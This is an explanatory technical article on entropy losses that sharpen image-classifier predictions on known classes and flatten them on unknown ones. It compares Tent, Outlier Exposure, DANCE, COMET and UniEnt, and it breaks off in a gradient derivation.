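# The entropy loss that sharpens predictions on known classes and flattens them on inputs flagged as unknown

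## Why closed-set classifiers give confident answers on unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Its developers choose the labels, collect examples of each, and adjust the weights of a neural network until its outputs match the labels. Researchers call such a model a closed-set classifier because it assigns every input to one of the listed classes. A classifier for cats, dogs, horses and sheep has no correct label for a photograph of a zebra, but it still returns one of the four, often with a high probability. One remedy is to keep adjusting the model while it is in use, with a loss that sharpens predictions on inputs flagged as known and flattens them on inputs flagged as unknown.

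### Softmax and entropy

Let $K$ be the number of classes. For each input the network computes $K$ raw scores, the logits $l_1, \dots, l_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{l_j}}$$

The softmax denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the $K$ probabilities always add up to one. This leaves no probability for "none of these", an answer that softmax cannot return "by construction" (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018, *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*). Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tried sigmoid outputs, which can return that answer because they score each class separately and can all be low at once.

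Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, since adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. With four classes, the logits (4.6, 0, 0, 0) and (−5.4, −10, −10, −10) both give the first class a probability of about 0.97. If "horse" fits the zebra badly and the other three classes fit it much worse, the output can be identical to the output for a clear image of a horse.

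The usual summary of how spread out the probabilities are is their entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all classes are equally likely. Dividing by that maximum gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 whatever the number of classes. For $K = 4$:

| Predicted probabilities | Normalised entropy |
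|---|---|
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | about 0.12 |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | about 0.96 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1 |

In the middle row, the first class is twice as likely as any other, yet the normalised entropy is still close to its maximum. Normalised entropy also depends on the number of classes, $K$. A prediction split evenly between two classes has a normalised entropy of 0.5 when $K = 4$ but only about 0.13 when $K = 200$.

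### What training leaves open

Training compares the network's output with the correct label only on the training examples. In a well-trained network, the images of each class form a cluster in feature space, the space of internal representations from which the last layer computes the logits. The loss constrains the output on those clusters, but the same weights also produce outputs between and beyond them, where the loss doesn't apply. Schlachter and Yang (2024) add an entropy loss in *COMET* because closed-set training includes nothing from the space between the clusters and so doesn't guarantee high entropy there.

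Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and then gave it characters from the Devanagari script. They limited the network's feature space to two dimensions so that they could plot it. Many of the characters overlapped the digit clusters, and most of them received a high softmax score for some digit. A score threshold strict enough to reject the characters would also have rejected most of the digits.

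*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a classifier's confidence can approach 1 as inputs move far from the training data. The result covers networks whose only nonlinear parts are ReLU units (which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero), leaky ReLU units and pooling. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input $x$ is multiplied by an ever larger factor $\alpha$, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. The gap between the top logit and each of the others then grows linearly with $\alpha$. Softmax exponentiates this gap, so the probability of the top class tends to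 1.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two class logits depend on the input in exactly the same way within a region. Hein and colleagues reasonably consider this condition very weak. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce confidence, does not help because the gap between them outgrows any constant.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues nevertheless scaled up random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When they then forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, the networks still gave confidence above 95% on between 98.7% and 99.9% of it, depending on the training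 set. Radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from the training points, provably give close to uniform output far from the data, so the overconfidence comes from the architecture rather than from classification itself.

Entropy is not necessarily a better warning sign than the top probability. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your Limits* that if a single feature of the input moves towards an extreme value, then under mild conditions the output of a ReLU classifier converges to a fixed distribution, and so does its entropy to a fixed value. Averaging the predictions of several networks does not prevent this. The final entropy can be low or high, but past some point it stops rising as the feature becomes more extreme.

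Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, showed that a single layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside a layer to a standard size, keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network bounded however far the input lies from the data. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. Their theory covers regression, and a bound would help little in a classifier unless it were tight, because with four classes, a logit ten above the others already gives a probability above 0.999.

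However, a classifier's confidence can also fall as inputs become less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text models on eight datasets and found that predictions drift towards a constant as inputs grow less like the training data. For a classifier, this constant is roughly the share of each class in the training set, which usually has high entropy. They traced the drift to the features, which shrink as they pass through the later layers, so that the fixed bias terms dominate the output. Predictions did not drift this way on inputs built to fool the network.

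This corrects the claim that networks are simply overconfident on any unfamiliar input. But Kang and colleagues measured averages over whole datasets, and they studied inputs that looked different but still belonged to one of the known classes. The Devanagari characters also generally had smaller feature magnitudes than the digits, yet most still received high confidence scores. A shift in the right direction can still be much too small for a threshold to separate unknown inputs from known ones.

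### A new look and a new class

An input can differ from the training data because its class is new, like the zebra, or because it looks different, like a pencil sketch of a dog given to a model trained only on photographs. The right answer for the sketch is still "dog". Researchers call a change in how inputs look a domain shift, and a change in which classes occur a category shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, makes much the same distinction using the names covariate shift and semantic shift. Papers use the term "out-of-distribution", or OOD, for either kind of shift. Here an OOD input is one that belongs to none of the known classes, so the zebra counts and the sketched dog does not.

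Category shift comes in three forms. For a classifier trained on cats, dogs, horses and sheep, the shift is partial-set if the new data contain only cats and dogs, open-set if they contain all four animals plus zebras, and open-partial-set if they contain cats, dogs and zebras but no horses or sheep. The form is usually not known in advance, so a method has to handle all three.

A change of domain and an unknown class can both raise the entropy of a prediction. A model may give the same flat probabilities for a sketch of a dog, which it should label, as for a zebra, an unknown class it should reject. Schlachter and Yang found that this makes the partial-set case harder than it looks. The data contain no unknown classes, but methods still tend to reject known ones because the domain has changed.

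### Rejecting, guessing labels and adapting

The simplest way to let a closed-set classifier answer "none of these" is to set a threshold on the entropy of its predictions. Below the threshold the model returns its top class, and above it the model returns "unknown". Schlachter and Yang set the threshold at a normalised entropy of 0.5. With four classes and the leftover probability spread evenly, the model then returns its top class once that class's probability reaches about 0.81. The threshold doesn't change the model's weights, so it works only if unfamiliar inputs already produce high entropy. If the model assigns a zebra a 97% probability of being a horse, the normalised entropy is 0.12 and the model returns "horse".

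This motivates changing the entropies themselves. Test-time adaptation updates a trained model, called the source model, on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, without the original training data, which may be private or too large to store. In the online version, inputs arrive in batches, and the model must predict on each batch immediately and can use it for only one round of updates. In the offline version, the whole unlabelled set is available before the model predicts anything. *GMM-COMET* (Schlachter and Yang, 2026) addresses the harder continual version, in which the domain changes repeatedly without warning and errors can accumulate.

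Because these methods have no true labels to learn from, many use pseudo-labels, which are guesses that an algorithm produces and then treats as correct. When new classes can occur, "unknown" is another possible pseudo-label. A basic scheme also uses entropy to assign these labels. It gives low-entropy inputs their top class, marks high-entropy inputs as unknown, and leaves those in between out of the update. This is circular, because the pseudo-labels come from a model whose confidence is in doubt. If the model confidently labels a zebra as a horse, training on that label will make it more confident in the error.

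### Measuring success

A model that rejects everything never mislabels a zebra, and a model that rejects nothing never turns away a dog. To reward doing both jobs, most work on adaptation under category shift reports the H-score, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on known classes and the accuracy at rejecting unknown ones:

$$H = \frac{2 \cdot acc_{known} \cdot acc_{unknown}}{acc_{known} + acc_{unknown}}$$

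Suppose a model labels 90% of the known animals correctly and rejects 30% of the zebras. The ordinary average is 60%, but the H-score is $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.45$, or 45%. A model that manages 60% on both tasks scores 60%, and one that never rejects anything scores zero. *Unified Optimal Transport Framework for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2022) credits the H-score to an earlier method, CMU, and says it was inspired by the F1-score, a standard measure in information retrieval. *Universal Domain Adaptation from Foundation Models* (2023) notes that the H-score isn't useful when the data contain no unknown classes, and partial-set experiments report plain accuracy instead.

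Two other measures, AUROC and FPR95, assess only how well a score, such as entropy, separates known inputs from unknown ones. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen unknown input as more likely to be unknown than a randomly chosen known one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. *In or Out?* (2023) defines FPR95 as the share of unknown inputs the model accepts when the threshold is set so that it accepts 95% of known inputs. A lower FPR95 is better.

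*Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) criticizes the H-score for depending on a hand-chosen threshold. AUROC needs no threshold, but the paper notes that it doesn't measure whether the accepted dogs get the label "dog". A method can therefore score well on one measure and poorly on another.

By these measures, an ordinary network's confidence helps separate known inputs from unknown ones, but does so imperfectly. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects earlier results in which the AUROC of softmax confidence ranges from roughly 75% to 99%, depending on the datasets. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard network trained on CIFAR-10 had a mean top probability of 98% on images from its own classes, 84% on photographs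 of house numbers and 86% on images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the gap was much larger, with means of 80% on known images and 36% to 48% on five collections of unknown ones. Even there, the confidence scores overlapped so much that a threshold accepting 95% of the known images also accepted 53% to 72% of the unknown ones (the FPR95).

A domain shift can eliminate the difference in confidence between known and unknown inputs. Li and Shelhamer corrupted both the known and the unknown images with noise, blur and similar damage, and tested models before any adaptation. With CIFAR-10 as the known set and house numbers as the unknown one, AUROC was 77.9% and FPR95 was 79.5%. With ImageNet as the known set and ImageNet-O, a collection of new but visually related objects, as the unknown one, AUROC was 43.5% and FPR95 was 95.8%. In the ImageNet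 test, the model labelled only 18.2% of the known images correctly, and the AUROC below 50% means that it tended to be more confident about the unknown images than about the known ones.

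## Earlier losses that sharpened or flattened predictions

The loss that lowers entropy on known inputs and raises it on unknown ones combines two older ideas. Sharpening comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Flattening comes from research on rejecting unknown classes, and early versions relied on training images already known to be outliers.

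### Entropy minimisation on unlabelled data

Ordinary training raises the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For an unlabelled example, any of the $K$ classes could be correct, so the relevant probability is the sum over all of them. That sum is always 1, so its logarithm is 0 whatever the model's weights are, and training learns nothing from the example. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, concluded that unlabelled data help only with an added assumption about how inputs relate to classes.

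They assumed that the classes overlap little, because earlier theory had shown that unlabelled examples carry less information as the overlap grows. If the classes are well separated, a good model should be confident about nearly every example. Their method therefore maximises

$$C = \sum_{i \in \text{labelled}} \log p_{y_i}(x_i) \; - \; \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{unlabelled}} H(p(x_i))$$

where $y_i$ is the correct class of example $x_i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the entropy term. Entropy is highest near the boundary between two classes, so this term tends to move the boundary into regions with few examples.

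A classifier trained on the labelled examples alone had an average error of 14.9% on artificial data with two classes, across 75 combinations of overlap and sample size. The entropy term reduced this to 14.1%, and knowing every label would have reduced it to 10.4%. On photographs of seven facial expressions, the error fell from 53.6% to 52.0%, a difference within the reported uncertainty.

Grandvalet and Bengio chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on labelled examples held out from training. This gives some protection when the assumption is false. In one test, where the true class boundary ran through the middle of each cluster, cross-validation gave a $\lambda$ close to zero, and the model was about as accurate as one trained on labelled examples alone.

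The method also assumes that every unlabelled example belongs to one of the $K$ classes. One test included outliers, but they were extreme members of the test's two classes, not members of a third. If the unlabelled data contained a zebra, the entropy term would push the model towards confidently predicting cat, dog, horse or sheep.

### Tent: entropy as the only loss

In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) used entropy minimisation as the only loss for test-time adaptation. They had observed that a model's low-entropy predictions on corrupted images were more often correct, and that stronger corruption raised both entropy and error.

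Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers. For each feature channel, such a layer subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a scale $\gamma$ and adds a shift $\beta$. Tent discards the means and standard deviations stored during training and recomputes them from each incoming batch. After the network predicts labels for the batch, Tent takes one gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the mean entropy of those predictions, and the new values take effect from the next batch. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's weights. When Wang and colleagues updated all the weights instead, the network never performed better than the unadapted model.

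The entropy of a single prediction can be minimised trivially by putting all the probability on whichever class already leads. Tent avoids this shortcut by averaging entropy over a batch and updating only weights that all inputs share, although entropy minimisation can still collapse during long runs. Tent reduced the error on corrupted ImageNet images to 44.0%, from 49.9% with recomputed means and standard deviations alone. However, when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

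In all these tests the inputs belonged to the classes the model had learned. Tent lowers entropy across the whole batch, so any zebras would count towards the loss just as the dogs do. Later methods were more selective. EATA, for example, updates the model only on inputs whose entropy is below a threshold (*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, 2023). *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) credits EATA with the finding that adapting on high-entropy inputs can hurt performance. EATA's filter keeps an uncertain zebra out of the update but does not raise its entropy.

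### The Entropic Open-Set loss

Dhamija and colleagues worked on the flattening half in 2018. To the labelled images of known classes they added training outliers, which are images known to belong to none of those classes. Detection systems commonly gave such images an extra output of their own, a background class. Dhamija and colleagues objected that this forces all unknown inputs into one region of feature space, however different they are from one another. They kept the $K$ original outputs and asked for equal probabilities on outliers:

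$$J_E(x) = \begin{cases} -\log p_c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a known input of class } c \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{K}\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a training outlier} \end{cases}$$

The first line is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when all the logits are equal. Since the logarithm is concave, the average of the $\log p_k$ cannot exceed the logarithm of the average $p_k$, which is $\log(1/K)$. The loss is therefore at least $\log K$, with equality only when every $p_k$ equals $1/K$, which under softmax means that all the logits are equal.

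This minimum is also the point of maximum entropy, but the loss and entropy differ elsewhere. For the zebra that a four-class model classifies as a horse with 97% probability, the outlier loss is about 3.46, against a minimum of 1.39. The loss grows without limit as the other three probabilities approach zero, whereas entropy never falls below zero, and this difference affects the gradients.

The digit experiment described earlier used Latin letters as training outliers and Devanagari characters as the unknown test inputs. The loss raised mean entropy on the Devanagari characters from 0.32 to 1.98 (the maximum for ten classes is about 2.30), but on digits only from 0.015 to 0.050. A second experiment used CIFAR-10 as the known classes and half of the CIFAR-100 superclasses as training outliers, and tested on the other half and on house numbers. The experiments measured the share of known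 inputs that the model both accepts and labels correctly, at a threshold that accepts a fixed share of unknown inputs. The table shows the results when that fixed share is 1%.

| Training method | Digits vs Devanagari | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs unseen CIFAR-100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 7.8% | 46.0% | 23.4% |
| Background class | 75.3% | 48.0% | 34.3% |
| Entropic Open-Set loss | 95.8% | 42.8% | 35.0% |
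| Objectosphere loss | 96.6% | 50.7% | 36.0% |

The Entropic Open-Set loss gained a great deal on Devanagari but did worse than plain softmax on house numbers. House numbers look little like the CIFAR-100 outliers used in training, and Dhamija and colleagues also found in other tests that the choice of outliers matters. Training the digit classifier with small photographs as outliers did not make it more robust to letters, but training it with letters made it more robust to photographs. They attributed this to the letters' resemblance to digits, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

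### Shrinking the features as well

The last row of the table adds a condition on the feature vector $F(x)$. If the network's last layer has no bias terms, each logit is the product $w_k \cdot F(x)$ of a class's weight vector and the features, so a zero feature vector gives equal logits and the smallest possible outlier loss. But a long feature vector can also reach the minimum if it is at right angles to every $w_k$. A small disturbance of such a vector could then produce a confident prediction. The Objectosphere loss removes these other minima by penalising length:

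$$J_R(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert F(x) \rVert, 0)^2 & \text{for known inputs} \\[4pt] \lVert F(x) \rVert^2 & \text{for training outliers} \end{cases}$$

The extra term pulls the features of outliers towards zero and pushes those of known inputs beyond a minimum length $\xi$. In the two-dimensional feature space of the digit network, ten weight vectors normally leave no direction at right angles to all of them. The CIFAR-10 network has 1,024 feature dimensions, which leaves at least 1,014 independent directions of this kind. This fits the results, in which the extra term made little difference on digits but recovered about eight percentage points on house numbers. Multiplying each softmax score by the feature length before applying the threshold raised the house-number figure further, to 54.5%.

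Later comparisons disagree about how much these losses add. *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) tested them on simulated patient records with 160 known diseases and 160 unknown ones chosen for their similar symptoms. When the models accepted 10% of the unknown cases, those trained with a background class correctly diagnosed 79.3% of the known-disease cases, compared with 75.2% for the Entropic Open-Set loss and 74.8% for plain softmax. The Objectosphere loss brought no further gain. In *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021), the Objectosphere loss cut inconclusive outcomes by 89% relative to the Entropic Open-Set loss. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) found very large gains from the Entropic Open-Set loss on the kinds of outliers used in training, but concluded that unpredictable kinds of unknown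 input require other solutions.

### Broader sets of outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used the same uniform target on much more varied data. They fine-tuned classifiers with the usual loss on known images plus $\lambda$ times the uniform-target loss on outliers, with $\lambda = 0.5$ in the image experiments. For classifiers of small photographs, the training outliers came from a collection of 80 million web images with the CIFAR images removed, and the test outliers came from separate datasets. Mean AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% with CIFAR-10 as the known set and from 73.1% to 87.9% with CIFAR-100.

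The variety of the training outliers mattered. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its only outliers came from CIFAR-10, and classifiers trained with noisy copies of known images as outliers did not learn to detect other kinds. But the training outliers didn't have to resemble the test outliers. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis and letters, although its AUROC was already about 98%. This result is more encouraging than the digit experiment of Dhamija and colleagues, perhaps because the web images were far more varied.

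*Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2020) applied the uniform target to networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The outliers were everyday photographs containing none of the street-scene classes. On a test set of unexpected road obstacles, with the entropy threshold set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, the share of ordinary pixels flagged by mistake fell from 35% to 9%. The standard segmentation score fell only from 0.90 to 0.89, though a weaker network's score fell from 0.80 to 0.76.

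The flattening also spread to known objects. At a normalised entropy threshold of 0.6, missed obstacles fell from 1,084 to 613, but false alarms rose from 158 to 327. Chan and colleagues added a second, simple classifier to filter out false alarms.

### DANCE: separating entropies without labels for "unknown"

Saito, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision*, joined sharpening and flattening in one loss that needs no known outliers. Their method, DANCE, trains on labelled images from one domain and unlabelled images from another, which may contain unknown classes. It uses the model's own entropy to decide which way to push each unlabelled image:

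$$L_{es}(p) = \begin{cases} -\lvert H(p) - \rho \rvert & \text{if } \lvert H(p) - \rho \rvert > m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \rho = \frac{\log K}{2}$$

The midpoint $\rho$ is half of the maximum entropy. Minimising the loss lowers the entropy of images below the midpoint and raises it for those above. Images whose entropy is within a margin $m$ of the midpoint have no effect, because their flags are the least reliable. Saito and colleagues set $m = 0.5$.

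With four classes, this loss sharpens predictions whose normalised entropy is below about 0.14 and flattens those above about 0.86. With 20 classes, the limits are about 0.33 and 0.67, because the margin stays fixed while the maximum entropy grows. With two classes, the loss is always zero, because the entropy is never more than 0.35 from the midpoint, which is within the margin.

DANCE also keeps the usual loss on the labelled images, normalises the two domains separately, and moves each unlabelled image's features towards either a similar unlabelled image or a class's weight vector. The full method reached an average accuracy of 77.3% over twelve combinations of dataset and category shift, against 61.7% for a model trained only on the labelled images. It was the only method tested that improved on that model in every combination.

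These averages give little weight to rejection. The open-set tests count "unknown" as one class among several, so with ten known classes a model that never rejects anything could score up to 91%. On the Office dataset, which has ten known classes in this test, DANCE raised the average from 89.1% to 94.1%. Saito and colleagues also list the accuracy on known classes alone, which makes it possible to calculate the share of unknown images rejected. That share rose only from about 55% to 58% on average across six pairs of domains, and it fell in two of them.

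It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the entropy loss. Saito and colleagues compared the full method with its clustering part alone by training a new linear classifier on the features from each, with one labelled image per class. Adding the entropy loss changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +1.9 percentage points. This tests how well the features group images by class rather than how well entropy separates known from unknown.

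### Replacing true labels with guesses

With a true "unknown" label, the correction is strongest where the model is most wrong. The Entropic Open-Set loss is large for the zebra with a 97% "horse" prediction, so training flattens that prediction. DANCE instead sharpens this wrong prediction, because its normalised entropy of 0.12 is below the limit of 0.14. DANCE also flattens a correct prediction for a sketched dog with probabilities (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), because its normalised entropy is 0.96.

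Katsumata, Vo and Nakayama (2022), in *OSSGAN*, examined the same substitution when training an image generator on labelled and unlabelled pictures. They first gave the unknown pictures uniform labels by hand. When 25% of the pictures were unknown, the generator did about as well as one trained without them, and at the other proportions tested it beat a version that forced each unknown picture into a known class. In practice a classifier has to guess the labels. Katsumata and colleagues argue that this makes a fixed entropy threshold hard to set, because nobody knows how many pictures are unknown and the average entropy shifts during training.

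Guessing which inputs are unknown removes the need to choose outliers in advance. The flagged inputs come from the data the model is run on, so they can include the kinds of unknown object it needs to reject. Some test-time methods already use this advantage, such as AUTO, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* lists among the few that maximise entropy on unknown samples.

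Semi-supervised learning, outlier training and DANCE all keep a classification loss on correctly labelled examples, which limits how far wrong guesses can move the model. Test-time adaptation has no labelled data, so it also loses this safeguard, along with the cross-validation that let Grandvalet and Bengio reduce the entropy term's weight when the term did not help.

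## The loss, its gradients and its variants

The entropy loss in COMET, Schlachter and Yang's online method, sharpens predictions on inputs flagged as known and flattens them on inputs flagged as unknown. The flags come from a mean teacher, a second copy of the model whose weights are a slow-moving average of the adapting model's weights.

### The COMET loss

Let $N$ be the number of inputs in a batch, and let $I(p_i) = H(p_i)/\log K$ be the normalised entropy of the adapting model's prediction on input $i$. The loss is

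$$L_e = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{flagged known}} I(p_i) \; - \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{flagged unknown}} I(p_i)$$

The first sum is the sharpening term, and the second, which is subtracted, is the flattening term. The loss is never below −1, and it equals −1 only if every input in the batch is flagged as unknown and has a uniform prediction.

The loss is meant to let a single entropy threshold separate known inputs from unknown ones. Schlachter and Yang expected predictions on known inputs to be mostly sharp already, because COMET's other loss moves these inputs back to the regions of feature space where the source model learned to be confident. The classifier still has to learn to flatten its predictions on unknown inputs.

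A known flag includes a class name, such as "dog", but the entropy loss does not use it. If the teacher labels a sketch "dog" while the adapting model gives the highest probability to "horse", the sharpening term raises the probability of "horse" further.

An input without a flag appears in neither sum, so its own prediction produces no gradient, though that prediction can still change because all inputs share the same weights. Schlachter and Yang left these inputs out because they judged that a few reliable flags help more than many doubtful ones. A wrong flag moves the model in the wrong direction. Unflagged inputs still count towards $N$, so a batch with many of them produces a smaller update.

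Dividing both sums by the whole batch size has another consequence. Suppose that a batch of 128 contains 64 inputs flagged known, 16 flagged unknown and 48 without a flag. Writing $\bar I$ for the average normalised entropy within a group, the loss is

$$L_e = \frac{64}{128}\,\bar I_{\text{known}} - \frac{16}{128}\,\bar I_{\text{unknown}} = 0.5\,\bar I_{\text{known}} - 0.125\,\bar I_{\text{unknown}}$$

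Each flagged input has the same weight, 1/128, but the sharpening term as a whole has four times the weight of the flattening term. This ratio varies with the mix of flags in each batch, and the loss has no setting to change it. If no input is flagged as unknown, only the sharpening term remains, and the loss works much like Tent with a filter on uncertain inputs.

### Its weight against the contrastive loss

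COMET's other loss is a contrastive loss on features. It pulls inputs flagged as the same known class towards each other and towards that class's average feature vector. It pushes inputs with different flags apart, and it pushes inputs flagged as unknown away from every class average.

The total loss is $L = L_c + \lambda L_e$, where $L_c$ is the contrastive loss. Schlachter and Yang set $\lambda$ to 0.1 on DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles covering 345 classes, and to 0.01 on VisDA-C, where a model trained on computer renderings of 12 classes must label photographs.

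These weights matter most for the classifier, the last layer that turns features into logits. The contrastive loss acts only on the features, so the entropy loss alone trains the classifier, with a step size proportional to $\lambda$ times the learning rate. The learning rate was 0.0001 on DomainNet and 0.001 on VisDA-C, so the product was 0.00001 in both cases. Schlachter and Yang kept the same entropy loss in GMM-COMET but used a weight of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001. The same gradient therefore changes the classifier's parameters 100 times as much in GMM-COMET. GMM-COMET also adds two losses that limit how far the features drift, but neither updates the classifier.

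Schlachter and Yang tested the losses separately and together by adapting a DomainNet model from photographs to sketches, with some classes missing and some new. Each loss alone clearly improved on the source model. The contrastive loss gave the larger gain, and using both losses gave the best results.

### UniEnt: separate weights for the two terms

Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, use the same two terms but average each one over its own group. Their method, UniEnt, minimises

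$$L = \frac{1}{N_{\text{known}}} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{known}} H(p_i) \; - \; \lambda_1 \frac{1}{N_{\text{unknown}}} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unknown}} H(p_i) \; - \; \lambda_2 H(\bar p)$$

where $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ count the inputs with each flag and $\bar p$ is the average prediction over the whole batch. The last term rewards batches whose predictions cover many classes. Gao and colleagues include it to prevent collapse, in which the model gives every input the same class. COMET has no such term.

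In UniEnt, the balance between sharpening and flattening depends on $\lambda_1$ and not on how many inputs are flagged unknown. In a batch of 200 with 190 inputs flagged known and 10 flagged unknown, COMET's loss would give sharpening 19 times the weight of flattening. UniEnt with $\lambda_1 = 0.2$, one of the values Gao and colleagues tried, gives it five times the weight, as it would for any other mix. However, individual inputs no longer count equally. Each of the 10 unknown inputs has a weight of 0.02, nearly four times that of a known input. If only one input were flagged unknown, it would have the full weight of 0.2, so a single wrong flag can do a lot of damage.

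UniEnt also gives every input one flag or the other. Its extension, UniEnt+, replaces the flags with an estimated probability $\pi$ that the input belongs to a known class:

$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \pi_i H(p_i) \; - \; \lambda_1 \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} (1 - \pi_i) H(p_i) \; - \; \lambda_2 H(\bar p)$$

Both sums now run over the whole batch, so the balance again depends on the batch's composition, as in COMET. The two weights on one input add up to $\pi_i - \lambda_1 (1 - \pi_i)$. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, this changes sign at $\pi = 0.5$, so an input equally likely to be known or unknown has no weight, much like an unflagged input in COMET. With $\lambda_1 = 0.2$, the sign changes at about 0.17. If an input has a 30% chance of being known, UniEnt would flag it as unknown, but UniEnt+ would sharpen its prediction.

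In practice, $\lambda_1$ made little difference. Gao and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 1 on CIFAR-100-C, a set of CIFAR-100 images with noise, blur and similar damage, and accuracy on known classes changed by at most about one percentage point. Varying $\lambda_2$ over the same range changed accuracy by up to 15 points.

The methods also update different parameters. UniEnt, like Tent, changes only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers. The classifier's weights stay fixed, so UniEnt can flatten a prediction only by changing the features that reach the classifier. COMET updates the whole adapting model by gradient descent, including the classifier, and updates the teacher by averaging. COMET can therefore flatten predictions more directly, but incorrect flags can damage many more weights.

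### The divergence variant

The Stuttgart group behind COMET replaced entropy with another quantity the same year. Schlachter, Wagner and Yang (2024), in *Memory-Efficient Pseudo-Labeling for Online Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation*, measure how far a prediction is from the uniform distribution $u = (1/K, \dots, 1/K)$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(u \,\|\, p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K} \log \frac{1/K}{p_k} = -\log K - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k$$

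The divergence is zero for a uniform prediction and grows without limit as any $p_k$ approaches zero. The loss pushes it up on inputs flagged known and down on inputs flagged unknown:

$$L_{KLD} = - \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{flagged known}} D(u \,\|\, p_i) \; + \; \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{flagged unknown}} D(u \,\|\, p_i)$$

Apart from the constant $\log K$, the flattening term equals the Entropic Open-Set loss for outliers, but it is applied to inputs flagged as unknown rather than inputs whose true labels mark them as unknown. The sharpening term is new, because the Entropic Open-Set loss used an ordinary classification loss on known inputs.

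Entropy can also be written in terms of a divergence from the uniform distribution, but with the two distributions swapped: $H(p) = \log K - D(p \,\|\, u)$. Maximising entropy therefore means minimising $D(p \,\|\, u)$. The order matters because the first distribution supplies the weights in the sum. A class with a probability of 0.0001 has a weight of only 0.0001 in $D(p \,\|\, u)$, so it contributes very little, but in $D(u \,\|\, p)$ it has a weight of $1/K$, like every other class.

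The method also changed the score used for rejection. COMET rejects an input if the adapting model's own softmax entropy is too high, so its loss acts directly on the rejection score. Schlachter and colleagues instead fit a Gaussian mixture model, which describes each known class as a bell-shaped distribution in feature space, and reject inputs whose likelihoods under these distributions have high entropy. Flattening the softmax output changes this score only indirectly, for example through the features. GMM-COMET also uses a score from the mixture model to reject inputs.

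### Deriving the gradients

Both losses favour the same final predictions for unknown inputs, but they differ in how strongly they push towards them. The gradient with respect to each logit measures this push. For softmax,

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial l_k} = p_j \left( \mathbb{1}[j = k] - p_k \right)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[j = k]$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. Applying this to $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$ gives

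$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial l_k} = -\sum_{j} p_j \left( \mathbb{1}[j = k] - p_k \right) (\log p_j + 1) = -p_k (\log p_k + 1) + p_k \sum_j p_j (\log p_j + 1)$$

The last sum equals $1 - H$, so

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial l_k} = -p_k (\log p_k + H)$$

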